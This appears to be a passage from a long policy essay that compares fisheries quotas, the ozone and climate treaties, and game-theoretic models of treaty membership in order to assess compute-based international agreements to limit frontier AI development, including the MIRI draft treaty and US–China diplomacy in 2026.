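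Quotas can also encourage waste when they limit only the fish that crews land. A fisherman who may land only 100 tonnes has a reason to throw small fish back and fill his quota with large ones that fetch a better price. In Alaska, boats fishing for sablefish discarded more sablefish than before. The weight of undersized halibut that died after being thrown back also rose, by about 39%, but the law requires crews to return those fish. Nobody knows how many legal-sized halibut crews discarded, because observers did not begin sailing on halibut boats until 2013.

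The most serious limitation for international problems is that someone has to issue the shares and keep everyone else out. A government can do this within 200 nautical miles of its coast. On the high seas, countries can agree to divide a catch, but a shipowner may be able to avoid the limits by registering a vessel in a country that has not signed the agreement.

Atlantic bluefin tuna shows both the problem and a partial solution. The international commission that manages the fishery set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, roughly double what its scientists advised, and the scientists later estimated that boats had caught about 61,000 tonnes. The commission cut the limit to 12,900 tonnes for 2011 and required documents tracking each fish from boat to buyer. Most of the tuna went to Japan, so checking imports there enforced the rules better than patrols at sea could. The stock has since recovered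 well.

### Rules that users make for themselves

Fishermen and farmers sometimes manage a shared resource without private shares or a distant regulator. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users of a commons were trapped and that outsiders had to impose a solution, as Elinor Ostrom recounts in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*. Ostrom, a political scientist, collected many cases in which users had solved the problem themselves. She first looked for specific rules that always worked and found none. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she instead asked what the long-lived systems had in common and arrived at eight principles. The wording here draws partly on Life Itself's *Elinor Ostrom's 8 Principles for Managing a Commons*.

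1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors who are users themselves, or who answer to the users, check the resource and people's behaviour.
5. Penalties start small and become heavier for serious or repeated offences.
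6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules.
8. Where the system is large, small groups work within larger ones.

Ostrom's work is poor support for the idea that communities manage well on trust alone. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of each fine, which gave him an incentive to count the cows carefully.

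The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that these features are usually missing where a commons has failed, which makes the evidence more convincing than a list of successes would be. But most of the cases involve neighbours who see each other often and depend on the same land or water for generations, and relations between countries are different. *A Climate of Disorder* (Maltais 2016) cites Ostrom's later view that trust and monitoring are weak at the international level, which led her to recommend action at many smaller scales as well.

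Mild first penalties also make sense only when the first offence does little damage, as when a villager grazes one extra cow on shared pasture. An agreement among AI developers could set a mild penalty for a late safety report, but not for a training run that might be catastrophic by itself.

### Why treaties with many members tend to achieve little

No authority can force a country to join a treaty. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to join and keep it without being forced. The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such agreements are difficult to make both large and effective.

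Each country either restrains itself or carries on as before. Restraint costs the country *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no country restrains itself alone. The members of a treaty do whatever is best for them jointly. If there are *k* members, each member's restraint costs *c* and brings them *kb* in total, so they restrain themselves only if *k* is at least *c*/*b*.

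If the treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition and one leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the others, so they stop too. The country that left saves *c* but loses the benefit of everyone's restraint, which was worth at least as much, so it has no reason to leave. If the treaty has more members than this, the others will continue their restraint after one leaves. The country that leaves then saves *c* and loses only *b*, so it gains by leaving. Members keep leaving until the treaty is down to the smallest number that meets the condition.

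With *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, the ratio *c*/*b* is 2.5, so three countries join. Each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while each country outside gets the full 3. A fourth country would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, half of what it gets by staying out.

The total number of countries doesn't change this result. If there are 200 and all restrain themselves, each gains 197.5, for a total of 39,500. The treaty of three produces a total gain of 592.5, about 1.5% of that.

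In this model, a higher cost makes the stable treaty larger but leaves less to gain, so countries cooperate widely only when cooperation isn't worth very much. At *c* = 150, the treaty has 150 members, but restraint by all 200 countries would be worth only 50 to each.

The result depends on which punishments members are willing to carry out. If all 200 countries could convincingly threaten to abandon restraint as soon as one left, nobody would leave. But once a country had left, the other 199 would each lose far more by carrying out the threat than by ignoring the free rider, so nobody would believe them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use a similar threat because racing is a sensible response once a rival races. For a treaty with many members, a punishment has to hurt the free rider much more than the countries that impose it.

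### How trade penalties change the choice

Trade restrictions can do this. Suppose there are 101 countries with the same *b* and *c*, and that members of the treaty restrain themselves and refuse to trade with outsiders. Each broken trading relationship lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.05. The table shows one country's payoff from joining or staying out, depending on how many others have joined.

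| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 35.5 | 38 |
| 65 | 61.75 | 61.75 |
| 80 | 77.5 | 76 |
| 100 | 98.5 | 95 |

A country does better by joining only if more than 65 others are members. With fewer than 65, joining would not improve its trade enough to make up for its net loss from restraint, which is 1.5. The free riding problem has become a coordination problem, in which countries want to join if they expect most others to. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both stable outcomes.

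As more countries join the treaty, each member also loses less by carrying out the threat to stop trading with outsiders. When 100 countries refuse to trade with the last outsider, the outsider loses 5 and each member loses only 0.05.

A treaty still has to get past the tipping point. One way is to have it take effect only after enough countries ratify it, so that no country loses out by joining while membership is small. This works only if the trade restrictions are severe enough. If each side lost 0.01 instead of 0.05 from a broken trading relationship, the last outsider would lose 1 by staying out but gain a net 1.5 by not restraining itself, so it would stay out.

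### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve production and consumption of five CFCs, and later to end both. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

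The treaty contained both devices from the model. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Parties then had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products containing CFCs from them.

Poorer countries had less to gain from phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals quickly and more reason to resent paying for damage that rich countries had done. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and it has since provided billions of dollars. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had demanded financial help.

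It is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions contributed, because so few countries stayed outside for long. This could mean that the threat worked or that countries would have joined anyway. The United States had strong reasons of its own. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites an official American estimate that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. For the United States, then, *b* was larger than *c*. Maltais calls it a "natural leader" on ozone for this reason, and thinks climate change has no such leader.

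Industry was also easier to persuade than it is on climate. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont and its competitors could develop substitutes and sell those instead. (Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to phase them down as well.)

When Russia and several of its neighbours failed to stop producing CFCs on time in the mid-1990s, the other parties provided money to close factories and limited where Russia could export, rather than expelling the countries. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. This resembles the graduated approach that Ostrom found in villages.

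### Illegal emissions of CFC-11

The treaty's most serious known violation came after CFC production had officially ended. All countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a CFC used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. They inferred this from air samples, which showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than it should have been.

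Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed some illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the increase. (Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so the legal level of emissions isn't zero.)

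In this episode, the treaty survived a large violation, and exposure was enough to end most of it without trade sanctions. But official reports had not shown the violation at all, and scientists needed more than five years to detect it and publish the evidence. The delay did limited damage because the ozone layer responds slowly. The scientists also had an advantage few inspectors have, because CFC-11 from any factory in the world mixes into air that anyone can sample.

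### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, intended to cut their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and countries that stayed out faced no trade penalty.

The penalty for members was weak too. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a limit for that period. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

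Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied in its first period, although some had to buy emission credits. The collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries and the financial crisis of 2008 made compliance much easier. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, because the largest increases came from countries without limits. Good compliance by a treaty's members is therefore little evidence that the treaty is solving the problem.

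The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Each country chooses its own target, must report on its progress and is supposed to set a more ambitious target every five years. A committee helps countries that fall behind but cannot punish them. Almost every country joined, as Barrett's model would predict when joining requires little of a country.

The Paris Agreement has probably done some good by making countries publish plans that others can compare. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but no other country followed its first exit. Still, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, while the agreement aims to stay well below 2°C. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have also reduced emissions, so it is hard to tell how much of the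 improvement since 2015 came from the agreement.

Maltais identifies several reasons why climate change is a harder problem than ozone depletion. Nearly every industry and region has to change, and fossil fuel companies have much more to lose than CFC makers had. The countries that have emitted most are often not those that will suffer most. Most of the warming from an emission also takes decades to appear, which tempts each generation to leave the expense to the next.

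Only 25 countries produce more than 75% of emissions, so restricting the negotiations to large emitters might help. But Maltais notes that the groups of large economies that already discuss climate have taken only small steps. The main disagreement, between rich countries and large developing ones, also exists among the large emitters.

### A climate club with tariffs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to add the missing penalty. Each member of the club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would apply whether or not making a product caused emissions, because its purpose is to make staying outside the club expensive. A tariff based only on the carbon emitted in making each product would be too small to persuade most countries to join.

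Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club with substantial emission cuts was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of only a few per cent brought in almost every region, but at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff could not hold a large club together. The more expensive the required cuts are, the larger the penalty has to be, as in the example with 101 countries.

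The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is optimistic. A tariff on all goods would also probably break world trade rules unless countries changed them. Nobody has yet tried Nordhaus's version. The climate club that the G7 countries launched in 2022 has no common tariff. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers of products such as steel and cement, but the charge depends on the emissions from making each product and does not penalize countries for staying outside a club. The case for clubs therefore rests mainly on models and on the Montreal Protocol, under which restraint cost much less.

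### How AI compares

The fisheries evidence suggests that a government limiting the whole industry's training compute would need to divide the total among developers. If it set only a yearly total, available first come, first served, developers would rush to use it at the start of each year. Giving each developer its own share would remove that reason to hurry.

Shares of compute would not stop AI developers from competing for the same market. A fisherman who lands his halibut in October loses nothing to someone who landed hers in April, and might get a better price, but a developer that uses its share of compute later or less cleverly than a rival may lose the market. If the shares were tradable, the leader could also try to buy up its competitors' shares, so a government would need to cap ownership. The Alaskan fishery had such caps, and the number of owners still fell sharply.

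Compute is easy to count, but it is a less stable measure of danger than tonnes of CFC-11, which do the same harm whoever releases them. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a fixed treaty limit, so the limit would become outdated, as the compute thresholds in AI laws do. The parties would have to keep tightening it and agree each time on how much.

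AI also lacks a substitute as convenient as the ones for CFCs, which let DuPont comply with the treaty and still sell refrigerants. A smaller or more specialised model may be enough for a hospital or a bank, but a company or country that wants to lead in AI has no safer product that would give it the same lead.

The most encouraging part of the comparison is that there are few frontier developers, though the number of countries matters even more for a treaty. Suppose only the United States and China could build the most dangerous systems, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 1.5. Barrett's smallest stable treaty then has two members, so it includes both countries. Each gets 0.5 while both hold back, and each knows that if it leaves, the other will stop holding back too. Neither can free ride, because no third country is holding back. This assumes that both want to avoid the same danger and that each would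 quickly notice the other cheating. It also fails if other countries catch up, and it does not apply to harms from millions of people using AI.

Ozone depletion did its harm slowly, which gave governments time to correct the ozone treaty's mistakes. Climate change is also slow, but governments have used that as an excuse to wait. With AI, society might have years to respond as people gradually hand over decisions, but very little time after someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Finke notes that one frontier data centre was built in about four months, the fastest so far. An agreement that took five years to discover a violation, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFC-11, would be useless against a project that moved that fast.

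The greatest difference between CFCs and advanced AI is probably military value. CFCs mattered little to national security, and the ozone treaty allowed exemptions for essential uses of related chemicals, such as firefighting in military aircraft. Advanced AI could help a country find weaknesses in an enemy's computers or direct weapons, so governments have reasons to hide their work and to fear that a rival is doing the same. Finke expects that a country that broke an AI agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation, unless the other parties could physically stop its development. That might not deter a government that believed it was about to gain a decisive military advantage.

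| Feature that helps an agreement | Alaska halibut | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Yes, weight landed at the dock | Yes, from company records and air samples | Mostly, especially for fossil fuels | Partly: compute is countable, but a given amount becomes more dangerous over time |
| Good substitutes | Not needed, because fishing continued | Yes | Increasingly | For many uses, but not for being in the lead |
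| Few producers | No, but one government could license them all | Yes | No | Yes at the frontier, no for AI use |
| Harm slow enough to correct mistakes | Usually | Yes | Yes, but the delay weakens the motive to act | Only for some risks |
| Little military value | Yes | Mostly | No, because armed forces depend on fuel | No |

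## Drafting a treaty that works through computing power

A treaty on AI development needs a quantity that governments can count, and most proposals use computing power (compute). The most detailed of these, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work), possibly for decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

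### Why compute, and what weakens it

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The amount of compute is known in advance. Compute is also easier to control than algorithms, which can be sent by email, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

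Taiwan's importance creates a diplomatic problem because China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to it, but follows its principles and admits international inspectors under a separate agreement.

Better algorithms weaken any limit on compute, because they let developers do more with the same chips. Gradual improvement gives some warning, but a sudden jump may not. For example, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

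A developer could also split a training run among many small sites. The MIRI draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, work on the same job or have very fast connections between them. This rule makes evasion slower and more awkward, but better methods for training over ordinary internet connections would make it easier again.

Finally, a limit on training doesn't cover the compute used to run a model. Since 2024, developers have improved results on hard problems by letting models work on them for longer. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were also already above the draft's training limit, many with published weights that no treaty could recall. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to act early, because once a model exists that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would be much more invasive.

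### What to limit

The simplest option is to cap the size of a single training run, but a large developer could still do a great many runs just below the cap. Scher and colleagues assume that chips work at half their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, a developer with a million H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three hours and do about 3,100 such runs in a year. Epoch AI estimates that three developers had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. The cap would stop them from training much larger models, but they could still do an enormous number of experiments to find better algorithms.

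The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar gap. It capped each country's total tonnage of battleships, but for cruisers it capped only the size of each ship. The naval powers built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit, and in 1930 the three largest navies had to agree to cap total cruiser tonnage as well.

A treaty could instead cap the total stock of chips. This would also limit experiments and running models, but a hospital's chips would count as much as a frontier laboratory's. A country could also devote all its permitted chips to capability research and none to ordinary customers.

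Capping the share of compute that goes to capability research comes closest to addressing the source of the race. In Gan's model, a common rule reduces that share. But the same chips can switch between research and serving customers within a day, so someone has to check what they are being used for. The boundary between research and ordinary use is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, for instance, much of the compute is used to run the model and generate attempts it learns from, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

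The MIRI draft caps the size of training runs and bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Members would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility, though the draft doesn't cap the total number of chips. They would have 120 days to find these clusters and move or register them.

### At what level

The draft has different rules for different amounts of training:

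| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| New model, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very strict. The ban begins at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another like it. Training runs would need approval from 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in about a week. That would cost around $7,000, assuming each chip rents for $2.50 an hour. Many university research groups would need permission for runs of that size.

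Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely would reasonably want a higher limit, since the draft's limit would rule out a lot of useful AI.

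### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and its members want it to exclude models of the same capability every year. They have to lower the limit as fast as the compute needed for that capability falls.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit after one year (FLOP) | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²³ |
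| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval equals a yearly fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is slightly above the range.

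The uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, so the estimate leaves out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Progress could therefore be faster than threefold. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the gains appear only at large scale and small models have improved much more slowly. If that is right, a low limit on computing power would become outdated more slowly than a high one.

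Drafters could write a schedule into the treaty that lowers the limit threefold each year unless the members vote to stop it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability actually fell sixfold a year, then after two years developers could legally train models that would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began, four times the intended limit. If it fell only 1.8-fold a year, the limit after two years would be almost three times stricter than intended. A schedule would still usually be better than a fixed limit, which wouldn't adjust for any of the fall in the compute needed.

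The MIRI draft relies on officials to make these changes. The head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and either could veto its decisions. A country that wanted looser rules could therefore block a lower limit by withholding its approval, whereas under an automatic schedule it would need the other's agreement to stop the limit from falling.

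The exemption for small clusters would also become outdated. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so Scher and colleagues think it fairly safe to leave them unmonitored. But if the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP fell threefold a year, the same chips could do it in 81 days after two years and in 9 days after four. Members would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

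Their main reason for restricting research is that the limit doesn't have to fall if nobody improves the algorithms. But a research ban applies to people and ideas, which are much harder to count than chips, and it would prevent some work that has nothing to do with superintelligence. A treaty without such a ban would probably gain a few years at most before its limits became useless or intolerably low.

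### Dividing the allowance

A treaty can set the same cap on training run size for everyone, but countries would have to negotiate their shares of any cap on chips or research compute.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has 12 million AI chips and China has 3 million, and that they agree to reduce the total to 10 million. If each gives up the same proportion, they keep 8 million and 2 million, and the treaty formalizes the four-to-one American advantage. If they split the total equally, the United States has to give up 7 million chips while China may add 2 million. The two countries seem unlikely to agree to either split. They might be more likely to agree to start at 8 million and 2 million and move closer together over several years, though the United States would then have a growing reason to leave.

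The history of naval limits suggests that countries can agree to unequal shares, but that such agreements are fragile. In a 1922 treaty, Japan accepted about three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States each received. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended in 1936.

An equal cap on run size would also affect countries unequally. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would give up the American lead in AI. The US government currently wants to keep that lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

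### What members gain and outsiders lose

Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate large clusters of AI chips. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, as long as the technical body tracked every sale. The whole Executive Council would have to agree to any sale of chip-making equipment, and it would consider the risk of the buyer later leaving the treaty.

The value of this offer depends on the alternatives. Suppose restraint costs a country $40 billion a year, and foreign chips are worth $60 billion a year more to it than the ones it can make itself. If joining is the only way to get foreign chips, the country gains $20 billion a year by joining. If its own factories improve until foreign chips are worth only $30 billion a year more, it loses $10 billion a year by joining. An offer of chips is therefore most persuasive before other countries can make good ones.

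Countries outside the treaty would get neither chips nor the equipment to make them, and might also face sanctions and visa bans. These countries matter because the gains from a treaty with few members don't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Like the ozone treaty's trade limits, a chip embargo gives outsiders a reason to join, but it also makes it physically harder for them to build what the treaty bans.

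Some lighter proposals rely almost entirely on trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation to certify countries whose domestic AI rules meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. The organisation would inspect how each government regulates its companies and leave oversight of the companies to that government.

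Governments would give up much less under this proposal than under the MIRI draft. But customs officials would struggle to tell which goods involved uncertified AI. As AI spreads through the economy, the import ban would cover more trade, making it a strong penalty but also an expensive one for the countries that impose it. The proposal also leaves out military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to cheat.

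Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on the windfall clause, puts more weight on shared benefits. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), he proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier development, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their control over chips to keep outsiders from undercutting the rules. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, under which the United States offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted safeguards. A country with no hope of leading in AI would lose almost nothing by accepting this offer, but China would lose a great deal, so the proposal is better at preventing new competitors than at slowing the United States and China.

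### Answering a breach

Under the MIRI draft, a country that discovers a banned training run must report and halt it. If a government allows the run to continue, other countries can apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually take stronger measures to disrupt the project. The draft also includes a process for settling disputes before anyone resorts to those measures. A violator could not excuse itself by claiming an ordinary commercial purpose, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence.

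Penalties after a violation may come too late, because a million H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 17 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. This is a good reason to require approval in advance, as the draft does for any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and agree in writing. Each country would have a veto over fairly small training runs in the other, and could use it to obstruct a competitor.

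Finke assumes a weaker treaty, in which a violation leads at most to sanctions or a complaint to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China can both veto the council's decisions, so a complaint against either would probably achieve little. Finke contrasts this with a scheme in which members hold digital keys to one another's AI data centres and can shut them down by withholding a key. That would be a much stronger deterrent, but chips would need new security features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. A member could also withhold its key over an unrelated quarrel, so governments may not want such a system even if it works.

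### How a party may leave

A treaty can end because it has achieved its purpose, or a country can leave because it no longer likes the terms. Finke examined the exit terms of comparable agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. These terms mostly describe how one country can withdraw, and none of the agreements lists conditions that would end the whole treaty.

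Drafters could leave out exit terms. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country could then leave only if every other party agreed, the parties had evidently meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. The convention makes a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a country might invoke this exception if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But people who write about AI treaties already discuss that possibility, so a government would have trouble claiming that nobody had foreseen it. It seems safer to address that possibility in the treaty itself.

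Alternatively, the treaty could expire on a fixed date unless the members renew it. Everyone can see when the date arrives, and a government may accept ten years of restraint more readily than an indefinite commitment. But developers who expect the treaty to lapse would stockpile chips and prepare their largest training runs for the day after, much as halibut crews waited for the season to open. They would also lobby against renewal.

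Members could instead raise the limit when a council of experts judges that the risk has fallen far enough. Finke points out that governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and might refuse to join if experts could overrule them. It would help to ask the council a narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a particular list of technical problems. But developers would then have a strong incentive to meet the literal requirements of the list, whether or not AI had become safer.

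Finke recommends a combination in which the limit holds for a fixed period and an organisation founded at the start then specifies the conditions for relaxing it. Governments could sign before settling the hardest question, but without knowing which conditions they would eventually have to meet. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up and began building, a member that gave notice immediately could resume development by the time the outsider had finished. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 72% had a longer notice period.

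A shorter notice period, though, gives the remaining members less time to respond. A departing country would already have its data centres, and with a million H100s it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, within two weeks of leaving. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring the country to return chips it had received as a member, or to keep them under inspection. Enforcing such a clause would be difficult. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United Nations still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

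### The proposals side by side

| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Run size and research, with large clusters in declared facilities | Run size | No compute limit, but a common standard for national rules |
| Level | 10²⁴ FLOP, adjustable | Left to negotiators, then rising in steps | Left to the new organisation |
| What members gain | Chips, and AI for permitted uses | Mainly a reputation for keeping agreements | Access to one another's markets |
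| What outsiders lose | Chips and chip-making equipment, possibly other trade | Members would press them to sign | Exports that involve AI, possibly chips |
| Answer to a breach | Halt the run, then sanctions and stronger measures | Damaged reputation, possibly sanctions | Loss of certification |
| End or exit | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Conditions set after a fixed period, with emergency withdrawal | A country can give up certification and accept the trade losses |

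Sanctions, damage to reputation, and offers of chips and market access all change a country's incentives. The treaty imposes coercive control through bans on training and research, required prior approval, compulsory registration of clusters, and the power to stop a training run.

Many clauses both change incentives and impose control, because a treaty affects governments and companies differently. A government might choose to sign the MIRI draft in exchange for chips and assurance about its rivals. Developers in that country would then have to stay within the limit and couldn't pay to exceed it. The certification scheme gives governments more choice of method. One could tax dangerous development while another banned it, as long as both met the standard.

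### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has adopted any of these proposals. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their draft doesn't exist yet. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust.

The United States and China have taken small steps of that kind. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two leaders reached no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

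The incident channel needs rules that neither country has finished writing. Consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

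On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This promise is useful, but it covers only how armed forces use AI and does not limit AI development.

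The incident channel was still only an agreement in principle, and its scope was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The article's account of the summit mentions no separate session of the dialogue, and it is uncertain whether the exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

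The United States and China also disagree about who should make the rules. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). A direct agreement between the two countries might avoid this dispute, but the dispute would return if they extended the agreement to everyone else.

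In 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signers asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier AI down. Such work is much easier for a government to accept than a limit, and it is a sensible place to start if the technology for checking chips is still years away. The signatures show that many specialists are worried, but they are weak evidence that governments will agree to anything.

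Such tools might help even without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, and they think this may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Export controls as leverage

The United States already limits China's access to compute through export controls, but for a different purpose than a treaty would. The controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI and military power, and they don't limit how fast American developers can go.

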